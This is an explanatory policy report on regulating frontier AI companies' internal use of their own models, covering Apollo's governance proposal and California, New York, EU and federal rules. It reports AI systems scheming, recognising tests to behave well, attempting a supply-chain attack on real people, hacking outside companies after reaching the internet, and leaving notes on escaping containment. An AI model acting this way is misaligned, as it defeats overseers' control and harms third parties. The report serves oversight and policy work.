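# Governing AI companies' internal use of frontier models as an alternative to banning automated AI research

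## What internal deployment is, and what a ban would forbid

Internal deployment means making an AI system available for use inside the organisation that developed it, while external deployment means making it available to customers or the public. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, do both, and their staff often work with a new model before anyone outside can. Engineers use the current model to help build the next one by having it write training code, generate training data and test other systems.

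Policymakers have mostly focused on what companies release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, made the case for scrutinising internal use as well. They argued that the most advanced systems will be used first within the company that made them, and that some may never be released. They reasoned that AI researchers are such a company's scarcest and most valuable labour, so a model that can do their job may be worth more in-house than on the market. A leading company can use such a model to extend its lead, so it has reason to keep its best system from competitors. In 2026 some legislators went beyond oversight and proposed to ban part of this work.

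### Two definitions

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They consider only highly advanced systems with broad capabilities, because small specialised tools seldom pose severe risks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internally deployed if it performs privileged tasks inside the company, whether or not outsiders can also buy it. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. They include AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure.

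Suppose a company sells a coding model that its own engineers also use to edit the code that trains the next model, and a law requires a human to review every change that an internally deployed system makes to training code. Apollo's wording would exclude this model from the law because customers also have it, while Charnock and colleagues' wording would include it. If the engineers began using the model three months before its launch, a law with Apollo's wording would cover it for only those three months, even though it would keep making the same edits afterward.

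The example resembles a real case. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI has disclosed that its research team used Codex, the coding agent the company sells, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

Apollo's definition may exclude less than this suggests. Stix and colleagues use "AI system" to mean the trained model together with the prompts and databases around it, so an in-house version with its own prompts and a connection to private code is arguably a separate system that only staff can use. A company could dispute that reading, though, and the task-based definition avoids the dispute. But the task-based definition is broad. A small, old model that produces training data is performing a privileged task, so a rule built on this definition probably needs a capability threshold too. It still seems the better fit for rules aimed at automated AI research, because putting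 a model on sale does not change its role in developing its successor.

### Automated research and the self-improvement loop

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, train, test or improve other AI systems, with people doing part of the work or none. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better successors, which then do the same. A company can automate much of its AI research without creating this loop.

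To see the difference, suppose human researchers need twelve months to produce a new generation of models, and AI tools cut this to six. If every later generation also takes six months, the company has automated some of its research and moves at a faster but steady pace. If instead each generation halves the time needed for the next, the intervals are six months, three, one and a half and so on, and the total never exceeds twelve months, however many generations follow. In practice the halving would stop at some point, because experiments need chips and time however capable the system that designs them. But even a few halvings could let a company produce several generations between a regulator's annual reviews.

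Most public information about the extent of automation comes from the companies themselves. Stix and colleagues recorded in 2025 that Google had used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Later disclosures cover more of research and model development. Besides OpenAI's use of Codex on its own training run, Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and its report that Mythos Preview made internal staff four times as productive on average.

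None of these numbers measures a loop in which AI builds better AI. The share of code that AI writes does not show who decided what to build, and staff who are four times as productive will not produce new models four times as fast if they have to wait for computing power. Benchmark scores are also less useful than they were. Charnock and colleagues warn that the best models may be nearing the point where their scores cannot improve further on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two of the standard tests of research and coding skill. They propose that companies disclose how long their models typically work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Those two figures would be a much better measure of how far people have withdrawn from the work.

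### Why systems inside the company carry particular risks

The same model can be more dangerous inside the company than outside it. A company may run its internal version with wider permissions and without some of the public version's safeguards. A model that does machine learning engineering may have access to training pipelines, the company's code and even model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), while a customer's chatbot has no access to its successor's training data. According to Charnock and colleagues, a misaligned or compromised model with this internal access could skew safety research, plant exploitable flaws in code, or poison the data that trains the next model. Internal models also get less outside scrutiny, because the independent researchers and ordinary users who can find faults in a model on sale cannot test one that only staff can reach.

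It is less clear how weak the internal safeguards are in practice. Stix and colleagues called it plausible that companies use these systems with minimal scrutiny and incomplete guardrails, but conceded that there was no public evidence either way. A little evidence has emerged since. David Rein, who works at the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. The exercise covered only one company, which had agreed to let him in, but it shows that a developer's own staff can miss flaws in the safeguards they rely on.

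Apollo concentrates on two harms. One is loss of control through scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. A company might unknowingly use a scheming system for automated AI research, or even in place of its safety researchers. The system would then gain access to computing power, code and other resources as a normal part of its work. If it also helped train or test later models, it could pass on its goals or weaken the tests meant to detect those goals. People would have fewer chances to notice at each step because AI systems would be doing more of the checking.

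The other harm is an unseen accumulation of power. Stix and colleagues imagine an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, within a company while government and the public know little about it. The company could gain economic and political power that no institution was prepared to check, and they suggest that this could disrupt democratic institutions gradually or abruptly. This could happen even with a perfectly obedient system if the people controlling it faced few constraints. Tests for scheming therefore offer no protection against it, and someone outside the company has to know what it has built. Apollo leaves out many other dangers, including most forms of misuse. Charnock and colleagues add sabotage and theft of the models to the list.

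### What the proposed bans would forbid

The federal proposal closest to a ban on automated AI research is the Human Control Over AI Act of Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes the bill based on a summary that Khanna shared with CNBC. It would outlaw models that recursively self-improve, as well as models that rewrite their central goals or their containment and shutdown mechanisms without human involvement. Companies could resume such work only after federal safeguards were in place and an agency had approved it. Employees who disable safeguards, logging or kill switches would face criminal penalties. In late September 2026, Khanna was still planning to introduce the bill, and no report of its introduction had appeared by early December.

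As summarised, Khanna's ban is aimed at recursive self-improvement, and much automated research might fall outside it. The coding model that edits its successor's training code is a hard case. If engineers choose and review the edits, a company would say that people are improving the model with a good tool. If the model chooses its own experiments and staff only approve the results, it starts to fit the description "recursively self-improve". The final text would have to define how much human involvement exempts a project, and companies would have a strong incentive to provide only that much.

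The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, defines its ban by the result. It would permanently prohibit anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. A summary that Sanders and Casar released before the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill itself covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The earlier wording arguably covered models already on sale. Both versions also include systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who break the law could go to prison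 for up to 20 years.

The more immediate part of the bill for internal deployment is a pause in work on advanced systems, which the sponsors define as those whose training took 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. Work would stop at once and could resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company building or selling such systems would then need a charter from the department. The pause would halt the training of large models whether people or AI systems were doing the research. But a threshold based on training size does not obviously stop a company from automating research on smaller models.

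Accounts of the bill differ on self-modification. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems that show "precursor characteristics" of superintelligence, including the capacity to modify their own functions. Stan describes this capacity as a warning sign to watch for. If Roll Call is right, the bill would cover self-improving systems well short of superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and no committee action was known as of early December.

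More recently, on 7 December 2026, California state lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote the moratorium bill, as Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports, and it has only begun to move through the legislature.

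In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the nonprofits Khanna consulted, published a draft international agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The prohibition would apply to human researchers as well as automated ones, so a company could not avoid it by putting people back in charge of the experiments. The draft is a proposal by researchers and has no legal force.

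The alternative is to allow companies to use their models in this way, subject to conditions such as tests before internal use, limits on who and what may use the model, reports to government and inspection by outsiders. A lawmaker can combine these conditions with a ban. Khanna's prohibition would lift once safeguards exist, and Stan reports that the bill would also license training and place independent auditors inside every frontier lab. According to Focal News, another California bill, from State Senator Josh Becker, would instead keep automated AI research lawful, but the state's emergency services office could restrict it or delay the internal deployment of a new model if officials found that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The federal Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is less restrictive still, and the Office of Rep. Whitesides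 presents it as a way to track AI self-improvement.

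## Controls inside the company: Apollo Research's 2025 proposal

In Apollo's proposal, Stix and colleagues make five recommendations for companies to carry out themselves: extend the company's frontier safety policy to internal use, write internal usage policies, create an oversight framework with two new bodies, share selected information with staff and government, and agree on a disaster plan with government. A frontier safety policy is a company's published document saying which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Stix and colleagues neither propose nor oppose a ban on automated AI research. They leave government intervention out of scope but allow that it may become necessary.

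For example, a company's engineers might want to give a newly trained model write access to the code that trains the next one, so it can change that code by itself.

### Testing and tripwires

An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would receive the model first and test it before anyone puts it to work. The team would look for dangerous capabilities and above all for scheming, because a scheming model could deliberately do badly on every other test. Stix and colleagues want outside experts to help with the testing and to have enough time, access to the model's written reasoning and permission to fine-tune it (train it a little further). They also suggest developing tests of whether a system would help someone stage a coup, which relates to their concern about hidden accumulations of power.

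The team then compares the results with the policy's tripwires, which are test results that the company has agreed in advance will oblige it to add safeguards or stop. Suppose the company in the example has made any covert interference with oversight a tripwire, and in 3 of 200 trial runs the model switches off a logging script without mentioning it. The team must now apply the safeguards the company committed to in advance. The model may propose changes to the training code, but two engineers must approve each one. Its access keys expire daily, and the team logs everything the model does. Apollo's list of possible safeguards includes all of these and a cap on the share of critical code that an internal system may write autonomously.

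This step fails if the testers miss something the model can do. Anthropic (2026) has acknowledged that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as giving it several attempts and keeping the best. A tripwire can also be too vague to work. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A company that tests only the finished model will also be too late if its staff are already using the model during development, as happened with Mythos.

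The safeguards also take a lot of staff time. If the model proposes 400 changes a day and two engineers each spend ten minutes on every one, the reviews take about 133 hours a day, the full-time work of about seventeen people. Managers would soon be tempted to drop the second reviewer.

### The board's decision

The team sends its findings to an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, along with a system card, which describes the model's capabilities, test results and safeguards. The board can ask for more tests or consult outside experts. It then decides whether the company may use the model internally. If so, it writes an internal usage policy that sets out which staff and AI systems may use the model and for what. The team switches on access only after the board has written this policy.

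In the hypothetical example, the board approves the model for thirty engineers who work on training and gives the sales staff no access. It bars the model from editing the code that runs safety tests. Other AI systems also need permission to use the model, so an agent elsewhere in the company cannot simply give it a task.

The board relies on information from the team, which the company employs. Stix and colleagues say outside experts would have fewer conflicts of interest as board members, but the company would still appoint them. They concede that such a board may not work if others can overrule or disband it, citing the fate of OpenAI's previous board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 and saw him return within days. Their other option is a board of government officials, for systems capable enough to raise national security concerns.

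Another weakness is that the usage policy conflicts with the company's incentives. Apollo wants permissions to narrow as models become more capable, but more teams will have a good reason to ask for access to a more capable model.

### Monitoring, disclosure and the disaster plan

Once staff are using the model, the team monitors it and the board supervises the team. Both rely on records of who used the model, why they used it and what it did. These records trigger alerts and automatic lockouts, and they inform reviews in which the board can tighten permissions. If the model in the invented case tries to edit the safety tests, the monitoring software suspends its keys until a person has investigated.

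Stix and colleagues noted in 2025 that companies did not appear to be monitoring internal use. That has changed at least at Anthropic, whose *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on automated monitoring, code reviews and other controls on internal use. But monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, point out that developers often build their monitors from their own internal models. A monitor may therefore share the flaws of the model it checks.

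The board would also decide what to share. Staff with access to the model would receive the system card and the usage policy. A government agency could receive these documents along with the test results and details of the safeguards. The public would get only an outline, partly because Stix and colleagues fear that more detail would intensify the race between companies. The obvious risk is that a board appointed by the company withholds something officials need.

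The disaster plan sets out who will do what if the other controls fail. Stix and colleagues tie it to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. Suppose the safety case in the invented example relies on two people approving every change to the training code, and an audit finds a change that only one person approved. Apollo would count this as an incident even if the change was harmless, because it undermines the argument for safety, and the company and government would carry out the plan. This definition is sensible because it lets them act before any damage occurs. However, it requires a safety case with claims specific enough to be proved wrong, and an agency with the staff and legal power to respond.

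### When a model suspects a test

The main technical objection is that a scheming model can pass the tests for scheming by recognising them and behaving well until they are over. Recent evidence comes from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

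Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to showing whether a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than only considering it. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews transcripts of behavioural audits, and an AI judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without one, it is hard to know how reassuring a clean audit result is.

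Bad results from tests for scheming are easier to interpret than good ones. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Tests for scheming can therefore still give a company good reason to add safeguards, though they are a poor reason to remove any.

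Apollo's design combines several measures instead of relying on one test. Stix and colleagues compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. In the invented case, the model needs two approvals for every change, whether or not it believes someone is testing it. If three safeguards fail independently and each misses one harmful action in five, only one in 125 gets past all three.

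Independence is a strong assumption, however. If the same skill defeats all three safeguards, as many as one action in five could get through. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. So the tests and the monitors may be getting worse at the same time.

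Anthropic's own assessment also suggests that the later safeguards are weaker when the tests have failed. In its August report, Anthropic argues that its safeguards are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment it knows about, or from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from misalignment that pervades a model without the company's knowledge, although it thinks severe cases of this kind are very unlikely to exist. With layered safeguards, unreliable tests still don't make the whole procedure useless, but the procedure then relies more on restricted permissions and human review, the safeguards that slow research down the most.

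### Deadlines instead of tripwires

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shorter list, with two safeguards for each of two thresholds. The proposal came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors include researchers at Chinese and Western institutions.

A company reaches the first threshold when giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and made safe, even if AI agents do most of the work. The company should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

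Some companies may already have passed this point. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview holds for its researchers and engineers, losing the model would cut their output by three quarters, while laying off half of them would cut it by roughly half. With any gain above twofold, losing the model would reduce output more than the layoffs would.

The second threshold is more speculative. It would be reached when AI agents could improve rapidly, for example within a year, to the point where they could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would need help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills, and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. By then, companies should be rapidly telling their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks. They should also have security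 strong enough to keep well-funded attackers from stealing their models and the models from copying themselves to outside computers.

Much of this overlaps with Apollo's proposal, but the timing differs. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and treat them as deadlines for work that should already be under way. They estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A company that relied on tripwires alone could not build defences against the best-resourced hackers in the week after a worrying test result, so it would have to stop using the model or carry on without adequate protection.

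The check on computing power also helps with models that recognise tests, because an unauthorised training run uses chips even if the model behaved well during its evaluation. But Clymer and colleagues warn that an agent could compromise the servers and hide what is running on them.

### The comparison with pesticides and chemicals

To support their case, Stix and colleagues cite industries whose products US law already regulates before they reach the market. A pesticide maker generally needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can run field trials of an unregistered product. It has to submit the results of appropriate earlier tests for harm to other plants and animals and to the environment, and the agency can refuse the permit. A laboratory must register with the government before it may even possess some dangerous pathogens and toxins.

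These examples show that a government can control a product long before its sale without banning research on it, but not that a company can be left to do this itself. The pesticide maker has to satisfy an outside agency first. Under Apollo's proposal, the company adopts the rules voluntarily, has to add safeguards only when a model crosses a tripwire, and may get permission from a board it appointed.

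The rules for chemical research are a closer match. A manufacturer that makes small quantities of a new substance solely for research doesn't have to notify the EPA, but it must assess the health risks itself and warn the people exposed. It loses this exemption if it makes more than the research reasonably needs or uses the substance for another commercial purpose. A model doing engineering work across a whole company hardly resembles a small quantity of a chemical in a laboratory.

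A permit system would not solve the testing problem either, because a model, unlike a pesticide, may behave better when it is being observed. Officials deciding whether to approve an AI system would have to rely on many of the same tests as the board Apollo proposes, though they would have less to gain from approving it.

### What the companies' own policies cover

The three leading American developers all have safety policies that apply to internal use to some extent. Stix and colleagues noted that OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework applied to AI agents, including "significant agents deployed only internally". AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reported that OpenAI monitors its models during internal use and runs auditing agents to look for misbehaviour.

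Google DeepMind's 2025 framework treated automated AI research as a misuse risk. The concern, in a passage that Clymer and colleagues quote, was that people might use a model that speeds up AI progress to obtain or spread other powerful models unsafely. That would not cover a model that sabotages its successor on its own initiative. The company had a separate, initial approach to "deceptive alignment", in which a model hides its real goals.

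Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that it poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this test. If Anthropic makes this determination between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The model may already be in use by then, but the August risk report also describes a review before internal deployment, which is closer to Apollo's first step.

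Anthropic has no direct equivalent of the board Apollo proposes. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead, and they inform the company's directors afterwards. The directors must approve the report only if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway.

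Anthropic's threshold for automated research is also high. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress. For companies at that stage, Anthropic recommends internal controls that would bind even the chief executive. The company does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

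Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The company dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It can still choose to pause. Between that rewrite and July, Anthropic issued four more versions of the policy without approval from anyone outside the company's own governance.

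## Reporting duties: what companies must tell governments and the public

A company can rewrite its own safety policy at any time, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that still allow this but require the largest developers to publish their policies and report serious incidents. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

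### California and New York

California's SB 53 is already in force. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (AGORA archive, *California SB 53*, 2025). Most of its duties on internal use apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded company that sold nothing and used its models only to build better ones could avoid those duties, but it would still have to report critical incidents.

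A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", the law's term for a frontier safety policy. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it reviews its tests and safeguards before it uses a model "extensively internally". A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

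SB 53 sets no standard for how good the safeguards must be. Analysts at the California State Assembly noted that the bill only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But if it breaks the framework in force, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026). That maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold.

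Large developers' frameworks are public, but their regular reports on internal use go only to the state. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. Companies submit these summaries through a portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

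Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Both periods start at discovery, so a company with poor monitoring may report an incident long after it happened and still meet the deadline.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's SB 53. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The act applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It requires the same confidential summaries as SB 53, but companies must report a critical incident within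 72 hours of discovering it, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

New York also requires more detail in the published framework, which must describe "in detail" how the company handles each risk (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). Large developers must also register. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which they must renew at least every two years.

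### The European rules

The EU's AI Act probably covers many internal systems too, though its boundaries are untested. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain why in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying a system for its own use. The rules for general-purpose models mention only placing a model on the market. But Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A company does roughly this when it gives a model tools and connects it to internal code, so most models that companies use internally would be covered.

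The Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption covers work such as building deliberately flawed models for safety experiments, but not the use of AI to speed up the development of a commercial product.

The strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, according to Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained*. Developers of these models can sign a Code of Practice that sets out how to comply. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The Code also requires a detailed report on each model. Charnock and colleagues point out that this report has to cover the model's use in developing,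 overseeing or evaluating other models.

It is unclear whether companies owe these detailed reports for a model they never sell. Kwon and Casper say they do not, because the duty begins when a company places a model on the market. On their reading, European officials would receive only a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents. But this seems hard to reconcile with Recital 97, because if an internal model counts as being on the market, the company should arguably owe the detailed report too.

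### What the reports can miss

When Kwon and Casper reviewed these laws in January 2026, they found three gaps, one of which is unclear scope. Neither state defines "extensively", so there is no fixed number of users, hours or tasks at which a company's internal use of a model becomes extensive. A model that thirty engineers use to rewrite the code that trains its successor may matter more than one that a thousand salespeople use to draft emails.

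The word "extensively" in SB 53 is ambiguous, but this affects less of the law than Kwon and Casper suggest. The word appears only in the rule about reviewing tests and safeguards before a decision. The duties to manage risks from internal use and to send regular summaries apply to any internal use. A bigger loophole may be that the summaries cover "any assessment" the company has made, which gives the company much control over when to make one.

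Another gap is that the checks happen at fixed times while the systems keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January and then alters it every day in February, through further training, new tools and new ways of working. By March the model may be far more capable than it was in January. But the company's framework defines which changes are big enough to require new disclosures, and each daily change may look trivial alone. The next quarterly summary may mention the difference, but the state will not receive the test data behind it. The EU's Code has a similar weakness, because signatories judge for themselves whether a change has materially undermined their earlier case for safety.

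Progress between models makes this worse. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a company's best model could handle ten-hour tasks at the time of one quarterly summary, its best model at the next might handle eighteen-hour tasks. Over the year that SB 53 allows between reviews of a framework, the growth would be about tenfold. METR's trend compares successive models, so it does not show how much daily changes improve a single one.

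Regulators still cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist, so they have to rely on what companies tell them. Kwon and Casper illustrate this with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025 that would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights. To use that power, officials would first have to know whom to ask and what to ask for. The bill would also ban non-compliant deployment, but the ban would not cover models kept in-house because it applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody.

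New York's register lists the companies that train frontier models but not their systems. Officials can probably already name most of these companies, since few can afford to train such models. It is much harder to learn what the companies are running internally.

Employees could fill part of the gap. SB 53 protects staff who report concerns if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law. Even in California, the protection helps only if the right employee recognises the problem and is willing to risk their career to report it.

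### The intrusion that neither law covered

In mid-2026, a model that OpenAI was using internally reached the open internet and hacked into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's monitoring and controls failed to prevent it. Neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report by Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) for the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

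California's SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Of the four kinds it lists, two count only if they lead to death or bodily injury: theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control of a model. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, and that risk must involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An intrusion into a few companies' computers that hurt nobody would ordinarily fall outside these three.

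The fourth kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Fist and colleagues mention reports that an OpenAI model being tested for its hacking abilities left instructions for future models on how to escape the company's containment, though the contents of those notes were still unclear. If the model hid the notes from OpenAI, someone could argue that this rule applied. But the developer would be the first to decide, and if it decided the rule didn't apply, it would have no duty to tell the state.

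Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Scott Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, considers the narrower law a mistake. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to work with experts on possible changes to SB 53, including a definition of critical incidents that covers cases like the Hugging Face attack (Office of the Governor, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026).

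A broader definition of a reportable incident would help more than a shorter deadline. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours makes no difference if the company doesn't have to report the incident at all. Requiring companies to report whenever a model accesses outside systems without authorisation would have covered the OpenAI case, without requiring anyone to estimate how close the model came to causing a catastrophe.

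### The federal bills

Newsom's office said in September that no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents. Two bills would change that. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, resembles the state laws. As Fist and colleagues describe it, the bill would require developers to publish a framework explaining how they review risks before using a model internally, send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If the bill defined those incidents as narrowly as California's law does, developers would not have to report another case like OpenAI's.

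The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, is aimed more directly at automated AI research. It would require reports on some models that only the developer's staff use, including any that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. A company would therefore have to report a dangerous ability before it caused harm. But the phrase "when unprompted" could create a loophole, because engineers usually tell a model what to work on, and a company could argue that a model which automates research when instructed does not qualify.

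Both bills had only been introduced when Fist and colleagues wrote in August, and neither had become law by the time of Newsom's announcement. Earlier, in January 2024, the federal government used the Defense Production Act, which gives it emergency powers over industry, to collect information privately from AI developers. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalised it.

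If Congress passed a reporting law, California could let companies follow it instead of the state's own incident rules. SB 53 allows this if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent, so companies might not have to file two reports on the same incident.

### What a useful report would contain

The state laws say little about what a summary of internal risks should include. A company could send California two paragraphs saying that it assessed the risk and found it acceptable. Charnock and colleagues try to fix this by proposing four categories of information to include, and they consider what a company might lose by disclosing each.

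| Category | Example of a disclosure | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far the internal model surpasses public ones, for example at hacking | Competitors learn the company's plans and speed up |
| Usage | Whether the model generates training data for its successor | Competitors copy the company's methods |
| Safety mitigations | Whether staff have tried to make the model fool its monitors | Attackers, or the model itself, learn how to evade the safeguards |
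| Governance | Which uses the company prohibits, such as a model changing its own weights | The company looks careless, or rivals use its weak rules to excuse their own |

Trade secrets are the easier concern to address. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish summaries and give the details to regulators or to evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements. A company could also delay publication, for example by telling a regulator immediately which family an internal model belongs to but waiting until after launch to tell the public. Charnock and colleagues say that the methods a company uses to train a model to behave well are usually safe to publish, but that publishing the exact design of its monitors could help someone evade them.

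The effect on competition between developers is harder to manage. If a company revealed that it had moved half of its computing power from customers to internal models, outsiders would learn that it may be automating its research quickly. That information would be valuable to a regulator, but competitors might respond to it by doing the same. Charnock and colleagues would publish only a rough version of the figure, or give it to regulators in confidence if even a rough version could intensify the race.

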